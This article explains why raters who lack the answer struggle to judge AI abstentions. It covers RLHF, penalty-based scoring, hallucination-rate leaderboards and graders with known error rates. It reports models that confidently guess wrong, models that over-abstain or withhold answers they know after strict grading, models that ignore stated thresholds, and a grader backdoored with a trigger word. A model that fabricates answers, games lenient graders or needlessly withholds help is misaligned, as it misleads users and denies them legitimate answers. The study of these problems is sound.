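# Can human evaluators judge whether an AI was right to decline when they don't know the answer?

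## What is an evaluator asked to judge when an AI declines to answer?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have people grade the models' responses. They use the grades to measure how good a model is and to train it toward the kind of response that people graded highly. Sometimes a model declines to answer because it lacks the information or is too uncertain, which researchers call an abstention. The evaluator, or rater, then has to decide whether declining was right, often without knowing the answer themselves.

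Suppose a rater with no medical training is comparing two responses to a user who describes a red, ring-shaped patch on the forearm that has been spreading for ten days. One response is "I can't tell from this information." The other is a confident diagnosis of ringworm, a fungal infection, with advice to buy a cream at the pharmacy. The description fits both ringworm and the early rash of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that needs antibiotics. A doctor would ask whether the patch itches and flakes, which ringworm usually does and a Lyme rash usually doesn't, and whether the user has been anywhere with ticks. The rater doesn't know to ask these questions but still has to pick the better response. The diagnosis is more useful if the patch is ringworm, but if it is Lyme disease, the user may spend weeks applying the cream instead of getting antibiotics.

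### Four outcomes that look like two

A model can answer a question or decline it, and either choice can turn out well or badly.

| Outcome | In the rash case | What the untrained rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answered rightly | The model names ringworm, and it is ringworm | A confident diagnosis |
| Answered wrongly | The model names ringworm, and it is Lyme disease | A confident diagnosis |
| Declined wisely | The model declines, and its best guess would have been unreliable | No diagnosis |
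| Declined needlessly | The model declines a case it would have diagnosed reliably | No diagnosis |

Anyone scoring abstentions first has to decide how reliable an AI's answer must be for it to be worth giving, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Even with that threshold set, a rater who doesn't know the answer can tell only whether the AI answered or declined. The rater can't judge from the text whether a diagnosis is true or a decline was justified, because the wording may be the same either way.

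Even an evaluator who knows the correct answer may not be able to tell whether a model was right to decline. A dermatologist with the lab result can immediately mark a diagnosis right or wrong, but the lab result doesn't show what the model would have said if it hadn't declined. To find that out, someone has to make the model answer anyway (researchers call the result a forced answer) and then check it. This isn't necessary when nobody could have answered the question from the information given. If the dermatologist can see that the user's description fits two diseases equally well, the model was right to decline, whatever it would have guessed.

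When developers collect training data, both responses often come from the same model. The confident response then gives a rough idea of how the model would have answered if it had been forced to. But a single response is weak evidence of whether the model can answer reliably. If a model gives "ringworm" in four of ten tries and something else in the other six, its diagnosis is unreliable even if ringworm is correct.

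### Safety refusals and hedges

Many researchers use "refusal" for any response in which a model declines to answer, but the word covers two different acts. In a safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to poison a neighbour, the model declines because the request looks harmful, and it may well have the answer. A rater can mostly judge a safety refusal by checking the request against a policy, without knowing any toxicology. In an abstention, the model declines because it is unsure of the answer, as it might when a user asks what is causing a rash. That question is harmless, and rereading it won't show the rater whether the model could have answered it.

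The wording of a response does not always show whether an AI is refusing a harmful request or abstaining because it can't answer reliably. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 people in which the basic refusal said only that the system was unable to answer the question. The same sentence could be a response to a request for a poison recipe or a question about an obscure date. Some participants saw a version that also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information, which identifies the response as an abstention.

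The same ambiguity affects the statistics. Nahar and colleagues, in their review of earlier work on "over-refusal", cite both OR-Bench, which tests whether models turn away benign requests, and HalluLens, which tests factual reliability. On one HalluLens task, an older Llama model from Meta had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it attempted, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. Turning away a benign request means the model misjudged the harm in it, whereas declining an answerable factual question has two possible explanations. The model may have underestimated its own knowledge, which is over-abstention, or it may have been right that it didn't know, since many answerable questions are beyond a given model.

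A hedge, unlike an abstention, still gives an answer. "This is probably ringworm, but I'm not certain" offers a diagnosis that is either true or false, even though the wording marks it as uncertain. According to earlier research that Nahar and colleagues cite, first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered users' confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Some responses are hard to classify as either a hedge or an abstention. A reply that lists five possible causes of a rash without committing to one gives the user some information, but two careful raters could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as an answer.

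### From a rating to a trained model

Developers collect ratings in two main ways. With single scores, the rater gives one response a mark, for instance from 1 to 7, for overall quality or for separate qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. Nahar and colleagues used separate measures. Each participant went through 18 exchanges and rated their satisfaction with every response, but rated accuracy only for responses that contained an answer, since a decline gives no answer to check. A rater who can give only an overall score has to weigh a decline's caution against its lack of an answer within that one score.

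In a paired comparison, the rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option to call a tie. Many such votes can produce a ranking. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives an example from work on interactive 3D scenes. Based on human graders' judgments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1318 Elo points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1271. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means winning about 57 of every 100 comparisons. A person comparing two 3D scenes can see nearly everything that should decide the vote, but the rater comparing the two medical responses can't.

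Three groups supply most ratings. Crowd workers take on the task through an online platform or a contractor, with written instructions and limited time for each item. Users rate responses while using the product, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two drafts. When they ask a factual question, it is usually because they don't know the answer. Paid specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers know much more within their own fields, but they also charge much more.

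The ratings then feed a training method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form it runs like this:

1. The developer has the model write two or more responses to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one, and the developer stores the request, the winner and the loser. A large pile of these records is called preference data.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the preference data. It takes in a request and a response and puts out a single number, the score it predicts raters would give.
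4. The original model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but the information still comes from the same choices.

In step 3, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

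P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives to the two responses. Equal scores mean each response has an even chance of being preferred. If raters pick the confident diagnosis over "I can't tell" in 70 of 100 comparisons like the one above, the gap that best fits their votes is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points in favour of the diagnosis. The gap is the same whether all hundred raters were dermatologists who had seen the lab result or none of them had any idea and most liked a firm reply, because the basic record includes which response won but not what the rater knew. A preference for firm replies is a realistic concern, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with declines.

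### How often current models guess

This matters more because leading models behave very differently when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis measures the difference with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual recall test introduced with 6,000 questions across six domains, including health, law and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A separate AI model then compares each response with a reference answer and classifies it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

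In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A response of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a table, the grader labels the response "not attempted". That label applies only when the response gives no answer, so "probably 28.0, but I'm not sure" is graded as incorrect.

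From these labels the firm works out what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, as a share of the questions it failed to get right. On 17 November 2026 it put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

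These figures come from version 1.1 of the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current set has 3,000 questions, all private, and each model goes through them once. Older rates are therefore not strictly comparable with new ones. Within the old version, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a large fall in September 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate but guessed far less.

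The running leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, offers more signs that how often a model guesses is separate from how much it knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the rate can vary with settings even within one model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 79%, but guesses fairly often when it doesn't know the answer. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it did not get right.

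The rate alone can mislead, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left over to guess on. For four of these models the firm's rounded figures allow an estimate of what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
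| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable's rate is about fourteen times Argon's, but Fable gives only about six times as many wrong answers and gets 31 more questions right. Which one is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Artificial Analysis can fill in the "right" and "wrong" columns only because it has the reference answers. Jackson and colleagues built the original question set with an automated question writer, which drew facts from authoritative sources, filtered out ambiguous questions and kept those hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. Without the reference answers, the rater from the rash case could not tell whether 24.8 or 28.0 was the correct answer to the coal coke question.

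The "declined" column is harder to interpret, even for an evaluator who has the answers. The method that Jackson and colleagues describe has no step where a model must answer a question it declined, so wise and needless declines are counted together. The fifty questions that Gemini 4 Argon declined may include many it would have answered correctly, or hardly any.

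## What makes a decision to decline right?

Choosing between a model that knows more and one that guesses less, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, means deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) do this with a simple scoring rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where the scorer chooses L to match the harm an error would do.

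Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. If it declines, its score is 0. Answering therefore pays only when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any chance of being right |
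| 1 | 0.5 | Better than even |
| 3 | 0.75 | Better than three in four |
| 9 | 0.9 | Better than nine in ten |

When L = 1, Fable scores 67 points per 100 questions and Argon scores 46. When L = 9, Fable scores −29 and Argon scores 30. The two models tie when L is about 3, meaning a wrong answer loses about three times as many points as a right answer gains.

The same rule can be written as partial credit: 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, as with a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses another equivalent version, notes that the rule provides an incentive but can't ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

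### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, which amounts to setting L = 0. A wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a model with a 1% chance of being right should answer. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best policy, whatever the model believes about the answer.

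Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, gives an idea of how much this matters. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost nothing. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by nearly five points. With L = 1, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. (Both would have done better by declining everything.)

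Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards or developers' reports. They found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its ten-point scale may favour guessing. An "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a fair response with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

Their remedy is an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question. An evaluator might tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Or the evaluator might say that only correct answers count and that the model should make its best guess. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the second instruction, it declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test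 came from caution rather than from knowing less.

An open rubric also makes the evaluation fairer. A model that isn't given the penalty can only estimate how much a mistake matters to the questioner, so an evaluator who then applies a penalty of 9 is holding it to an undisclosed standard. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying how much better each is than the next.

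Kalai and colleagues concede that real conversations seldom come with a rubric. The user with the rash didn't say "abstain unless you are 90% sure", so whoever rates that exchange has to assume a value for L, usually without noticing.

### The same abstention under two penalties

Suppose a user asks when a small-town railway station opened, and the model declines. An experimenter then makes the model answer the question 20 times, and it gives the correct year 12 times. The experimenter can therefore estimate the model's chance of being right at about 60%.

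With L = 1, answering would have earned 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so declining was a mistake. With L = 3, answering would have earned 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points on average, so declining was right. Declining is a mistake when L is below 1.5 and right when L is above it, even though the question, the model and the wording of the response are the same.

Twenty tries are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78% could plausibly produce 12 correct answers out of 20, and that range includes the thresholds for both L = 1 and L = 3. To settle a close case, an evaluator would need a few hundred tries, which a research team with automated grading could run but a rater with a minute per item could not.

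### Recognising an abstention is the easy part

People rarely disagree about whether a response is an abstention, and AI graders rarely do either. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had five people with master's-level backgrounds in computing and AI label 300 responses independently. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran two AI graders on about 3,300 replies, and they agreed on which were abstentions 97.5% of the time.

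The difficult cases are responses that both abstain and attempt an answer. The human labels in *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of tests by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), include a category for partial abstentions. These can be common. In an experiment described in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activations to make them abstain more. One model, Qwen 3.5, then abstained in 88% of its responses, but in 60% it also attempted an answer.

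Definitions of abstention differ. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it contains enough caveats, whereas Artificial Analysis grades a hedged guess as an answer. A written rule can settle how to classify these responses, and evaluators can apply it without knowing the subject. Deciding whether an abstention was warranted is much harder, because it depends on three things that the response doesn't contain.

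### What the evaluator would need to know

Whether a decision to decline is right depends partly on whether the question could be answered at all. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The question can't be answered without the dog's weight, so a model should say so. An attentive layperson can notice that the weight is missing, but it takes a doctor to recognize that a description of a rash fits two diseases.

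*AbstentionBench* labels every question by whether a model should abstain. The label depends only on the question, so it is the same for every model tested. This works well for unanswerable questions. For answerable ones, the label doesn't reflect how likely the particular model was to answer correctly, which is what the evaluator most needs to know.

An evaluator who knows the answer still doesn't know how likely the model was to answer correctly, and may judge by how hard the question is for people instead. A local historian may count it as a failure when the model declines to give the year for the station, even if the model would have named the wrong year nine times out of ten. The same historian may excuse the model for declining to give a detail that no human would remember, even if the model would have reliably recalled it from an old timetable in its training data.

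*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which eight models could abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. As with Argon's declines, the rate alone doesn't show whether Astra was too cautious, even though all of these questions were answerable.

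Some researchers nevertheless judge a decision to decline only by whether the question was answerable. In the training method that Gu and colleagues propose, the part of the reward for task correctness is −1 for declining an answerable question and 0 for answering it wrongly. By that standard, a model should guess even when it has no idea of the answer. The reward suits their aim of teaching models to notice missing information, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a model was right to admit ignorance.

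The evaluator also needs to know how much harm an error would do, which depends on how the user will use the answer. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. An error on the same question may also do more harm to one user than to another. A guess at the station's opening year that is 60% likely to be right is welcome for a pub quiz, but not for a plaque about to be engraved. Even an evaluator with the correct answer and a full set of forced answers can misjudge the decision to decline if they are wrong about what the user needs the answer for.

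### Do forced answers show what the model knew?

The evidence suggests that a model's declines are informative. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model working from retrieved documents, was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer and 10.94% of those it declined but was then forced to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, its declines fell by about 62 percentage points and its correct answers rose by about 6. If it answered the remaining questions much as before, it was right on roughly 9% of those it had previously declined. Declining that group was therefore sensible if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 0.1 times the credit for a right one.

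The main objection is that a forced answer comes from a different prompt, and models are sensitive to prompts. The instruction to answer may cut short reasoning that would have produced a correct answer, or cause a search for one that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. Moon found that answers changed between prompts. Whether the models seemed to have declined the right questions depended partly on how the analysis handled the changed answers and partly on which grader marked them. An evaluator can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by using several forcing prompts and checking whether the answer stays the same.

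Luck can also mislead the evaluator. Suppose a description fits ringworm and Lyme disease equally well, and a model always says "ringworm" when forced to answer. If the patient has ringworm, the model will be right 20 times out of 20, and its abstention will look too cautious even though it had no grounds for choosing between the two. Repeating the question won't reveal this, but testing many similar cases will. A model could also withhold an answer it has. If it kept doing so when told to answer, its needless abstention would look justified.

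A model may carry usable information about its own limits that its decision to answer or decline doesn't reflect. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used information inside ten small models to score how strongly each model leaned toward answering before the first word of each response. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Gu and colleagues saw a similar gap in written reasoning. On questions with missing information, one Qwen model noted the problem in 53% of cases but abstained in only 21%.

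### From one abstention to a policy of abstaining

A good policy will produce some abstentions that look wrong in hindsight, and a bad policy will produce some that look right. A model that declines everything is correct to decline every question it doesn't know. To judge the policy, an evaluator needs many questions and the forced answers to those the model declined. Here is an invented set of results for 100 answerable questions:

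| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by choice | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Declined, then forced to answer | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The simplest measure is accuracy on attempted questions, c / (1 − r), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share declined. Here it is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. This measure needs no forced answers, but it is easy to game, since a model that attempts one question in a hundred and gets it right scores 100%.

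An over-abstention rate is meant to detect that kind of timidity. The crude version is the share of answerable questions that the model declined, 40% in this example, but this also penalizes the model for declining questions it would have got wrong. It is more informative to force the model to answer the questions it declined. Here it would have been right on 14 of the 40, or 35%. With L = 1, the threshold is 50%, so declining those questions as a group raised the model's score to 42 − 18 = 24 points, from the 56 − 44 = 12 it would have scored by answering everything. With L = 3, the model scores 42 − 54 = −12 and should have declined more.

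That 35% is an average, though. The model might have had a 35% chance of answering each of the 40 questions correctly, or it might have always got 14 right and the other 26 wrong. In the second case, it declined 14 questions needlessly. A strict over-abstention rate would count only declined questions on which the model's success rate is above t. To measure it, evaluators would have to make the model answer each declined question repeatedly.

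Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure that asks whether the model declines the right questions, regardless of how many it declines. For each question i, let r_i be the probability that the model declines it and w_i the probability that the model gets it wrong. The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

Refusal Index = ρ_S = Corr(Rank(r_i), Rank(w_i))

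The index measures how well two rankings of the questions match, one by how likely the model is to decline them and the other by how likely it is to answer them wrongly. An index of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means the model's declines are unrelated to its errors.

Nobody can observe these probabilities from a single response, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes over the questions. In the first pass the model may decline. In the second it has to answer the questions it declined, which gives four counts like those in the table. They then assume that two hidden, normally distributed quantities lie behind the counts. The model declines when one of them passes a cut-off and errs when the other passes its own cut-off. They find the correlation ρ between these quantities that best fits the four counts, and convert it:

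ρ_S = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For the invented results, ρ is about 0.52 and the Refusal Index is about 0.50. Pan and colleagues found similar scores, between 0.36 and 0.54, for five open models on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

They also ran models with four prompts that urged different degrees of caution. The prompts greatly changed the share of questions declined but changed the index little, so telling a model to be careful mostly made it decline more, without making it much better at choosing what to decline. Across the 16 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, so a model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognize gaps in that knowledge seem to be fairly separate.

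By design, the index depends only on the order of the questions, so a model that declines 95 out of 100 can score very well as long as it answers the easiest five. An evaluator has to check separately whether the model stops answering at the right point for the stated penalty.

Moon ran this check on 12 versions of small open models, and they did badly. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their estimate of being right stayed the same. The threshold still made almost no difference when Moon told the models the probability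 that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. An evaluator who saw only the jump to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

Larger models have shown a similar weakness, though the ones Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question. Instead of letting the models decide, Wang and colleagues then counted an answer only when the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models under high penalties.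 All ten still scored worse than if they had declined every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

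## What happens when the evaluator cannot check the answer?

Kalai and colleagues' correctness threshold works only if the rater can tell which answers are wrong. A rater who doesn't know the answer will miss some errors, and each missed error earns a point instead of losing L. The illustrative calculation below, which is not a published result, extends the scoring rule to such a rater.

### When the rater misses errors

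Suppose the rater accepts every correct answer and catches a wrong one with probability d, the detection rate. (Studies of human evaluators often report the false positive rate instead, which is 1 − d.) A model answers a question with probability p of being right. If it is right, it earns 1 point. If it is wrong and the rater misses the error, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it also earns 1 point. If it is wrong and the rater catches the error, it loses L. Together these give

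expected score = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L)

In other words, the model gets one point for answering and gives back 1 + L points whenever the rater catches an error. Declining still scores 0, so answering pays when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + L))

With L = 3, the threshold falls quickly as the rater misses more errors:

| Share of errors the rater catches (d) | When answering pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | Better than three in four |
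| 0.5 | Better than even |
| 0.3 | Better than about one in six |
| 0.25 | Any chance of being right |

The model that names the railway station's opening year correctly 60% of the time scores better by declining if the rater looks the year up, but by answering if the rater catches only half of all wrong years. If the rater catches fewer than 25% of wrong years, even a model with no idea of the year scores better by inventing one than by declining.

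A larger penalty for the errors the rater catches could restore the 0.75 threshold, but the developer would need to know d, which differs from question to question. At d = 0.3, L has to rise from 3 to about 12.3. The same rater may catch 30% of errors about rashes and every error in simple arithmetic. With L = 12.3, the threshold for arithmetic would be about 0.93, so the model would decline arithmetic questions it should have attempted.

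### When the rater also rejects correct answers

A rater who can't check an answer may also reject a correct one because it sounds unlikely. Let f be the probability of that. The chance that the rater rejects an answer, rightly or wrongly, is then pf + (1 − p)d, and each rejection costs the model 1 + L points:

expected score = 1 − (1 + L)[pf + (1 − p)d]

Answering pays when the chance of rejection is below 1/(1 + L), which is 25% when L = 3. As long as the rater rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, this again gives a threshold:

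p > (d − 1/(1 + L)) / (d − f)

If the rater has no idea which answers are correct and rejects correct and incorrect answers equally often, then d = f and p drops out of the expected score, leaving 1 − (1 + L)d. With L = 3, a lenient rater who rejects 10% of all answers gives an average of 0.6 points for answering, whether the model knows the answer or not, so the model should always answer. A suspicious rater who rejects 40% gives an average of −0.6 points, so the model should always decline, even when it is certain. The model therefore learns to answer or decline based on how lenient the rater is, regardless of whether it knows the answer.

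Some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones isn't always enough to restore the tie. The threshold lies between 0 and 1 only if f is below 1/(1 + L) and d is above it. With L = 9, the rater must reject fewer than 10% of correct answers, or the model will do best to decline everything. Developers would want a high penalty where errors are dangerous, but those subjects are often hard to check. A developer who knew f and d could choose a different L to correct for them, but no L helps when d = f.

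### Graders with known error rates

Automatic graders also make both kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders in AI training, and the table below puts three sets of error rates from that review into the formula. The first two graders marked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the third marked a set that included artificially corrupted wrong answers. None of these tests involved abstention, so the thresholds are calculated rather than observed.

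| Grader | Correct answers rejected (f) | Wrong answers caught (d) | Threshold at L = 1 | Threshold at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Language model as grader | 16.2% | 66.4% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 98.0% | 0.82 | Answering never pays |

The language model's errors would encourage guessing at the lower penalty and too much caution at the higher one. At L = 9, all three imperfect graders would make declining the best choice even for a model certain of its answer.

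These rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers whose detection rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded got stronger. With L = 3, a wrong answer would go from losing about 1.7 points to gaining about 0.3. The same grader wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

The gap d − f matters even when the AI has no option to abstain. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed graders that mark each response only as right or wrong, and found that this gap, known in statistics as Youden's index, determines the direction of training. If the gap is positive, correct answers become more common. If it is zero, the reward favours neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Training also reversed direction at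 zero in their experiments with a small Qwen model on Python programming tasks, which used artificial grading errors.

In their idealised analysis, a lenient grader and a strict one with the same positive gap lead to the same final accuracy, though perhaps at different speeds. Adding abstention changes this, because "I don't know" gets a fixed score, unaffected by the grader's mistakes. A lenient grader raises the value of answering relative to declining, and a strict one lowers it.

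Both calculations assume that the grader's errors are random. If a grader reliably accepts wrong answers that share a recognisable feature, a model can learn to produce that feature, and the detection rate measured before training will be too high. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers made a grader accept wrong answers that contained a "python" trigger. The model trained with this grader had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader.

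### What models learned from judges without an answer key

The predictions about abstention can be compared with real training runs. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. This corresponds to L = 1, so answering should score higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of rejection is below 50%. Most of the graders were AI judges given the question and the proposed answer but no reference answer.

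One judge, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones. The average chance of rejection was therefore well below 50%, so the formula predicts that models will answer nearly everything, and they did. On new questions, the version of Llama trained with this judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 for the version trained with an answer key.

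Yue and Vance then made the judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama did learn to abstain, but it also stopped answering questions it knew. Before training, it could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Afterwards it declined to answer for 98% of them, while still naming the capitals of present-day countries. When they blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had declined to answer for.

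The 50% line may explain this split. At the strict setting, the four judges rejected 55–87% of the models' correct answers about former states but only 8–46% of those about present-day ones. Answering therefore lost points on former states, even when the model was certain, and gained points on present-day ones. Depending on the judge, Llama ended up declining 89–98% of the former-state capitals it knew and 1–6% of the present-day ones.

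The line doesn't explain all of the results. The 750 training questions included only 12 about former-state capitals that the model answered correctly, and Yue and Vance changed the verdicts on these by hand. With an otherwise strict grader, rejecting four of the 12 made Llama decline to name 85% of the former-state capitals it knew, even though a one-third rejection rate is below the line. With none rejected, it still declined to name 31%. The model was evidently also learning from the grader's verdicts on other questions.

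Even random rejections made models withhold answers they knew. Yue and Vance added random rejections to an accurate answer key until the models abstained as often as those trained by the strict judges. Llama then declined to name half of the former-state capitals it knew, and the other model, Qwen, declined to name 19% of those it knew. A faulty answer key had a similar effect. On one dataset, the key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they were worded differently. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs, Qwen learned to say "I don't know" to everything.

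A grader who doesn't know the answer can avoid these problems if there is other evidence of whether the model knows it. Before training, Yue and Vance asked the model each training question 32 times. If at least 20 responses agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Models trained this way did almost as well on average as those trained with the real answer key, because a model's consistent answers are usually right. On one dataset, however, Qwen often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the researchers needed some questions with known answers to find a better cut-off.

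These experiments used small models and AI judges, and human raters may make different mistakes. But the strict judge had some relevant knowledge. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the Roman Republic's capital and rejected the answer only because the strict setting required more than 98%.

### Backus and Little's model of experts

So far, the penalty for a wrong answer has been set in advance. When people judge human experts, there is often no such rule, and an expert who says "I don't know" risks looking incompetent. In *I Don't Know* (2020), the economist Matthew Backus and the political scientist Andrew Little analyse this problem with a theoretical model. In the model, an official must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical and asks an expert whether it is harmful.

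Experts are either good or bad, and questions are either answerable or unanswerable. A good expert learns the truth if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that nobody can know it. A bad expert learns nothing, not even whether the question was answerable. The official knows how common good experts and answerable questions are, but not whether this expert is good or this question is answerable.

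In the main version, the expert cares almost entirely about reputation, meaning the official's final estimate of the probability that the expert is good. The official wants an honest "I don't know" because moderate regulation is best when the harm is uncertain. A false claim of knowledge leads to regulation that is too strict or too lax.

Suppose there are 100 experts, 50 good and 50 bad, and half of all questions are answerable. If everyone is honest, 25 good experts will give an answer. All 50 bad experts will say "I don't know", and so will the other 25 good ones, whose questions are unanswerable. Only 25 of these 75 are good, so admitting ignorance lowers the official's belief that an expert is good from 1/2 to 1/3. Giving an answer raises it to 1, since only good experts would have one.

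The general formula for the belief after "I don't know" is

p_g(1 − p_e) / [p_g(1 − p_e) + (1 − p_g)]

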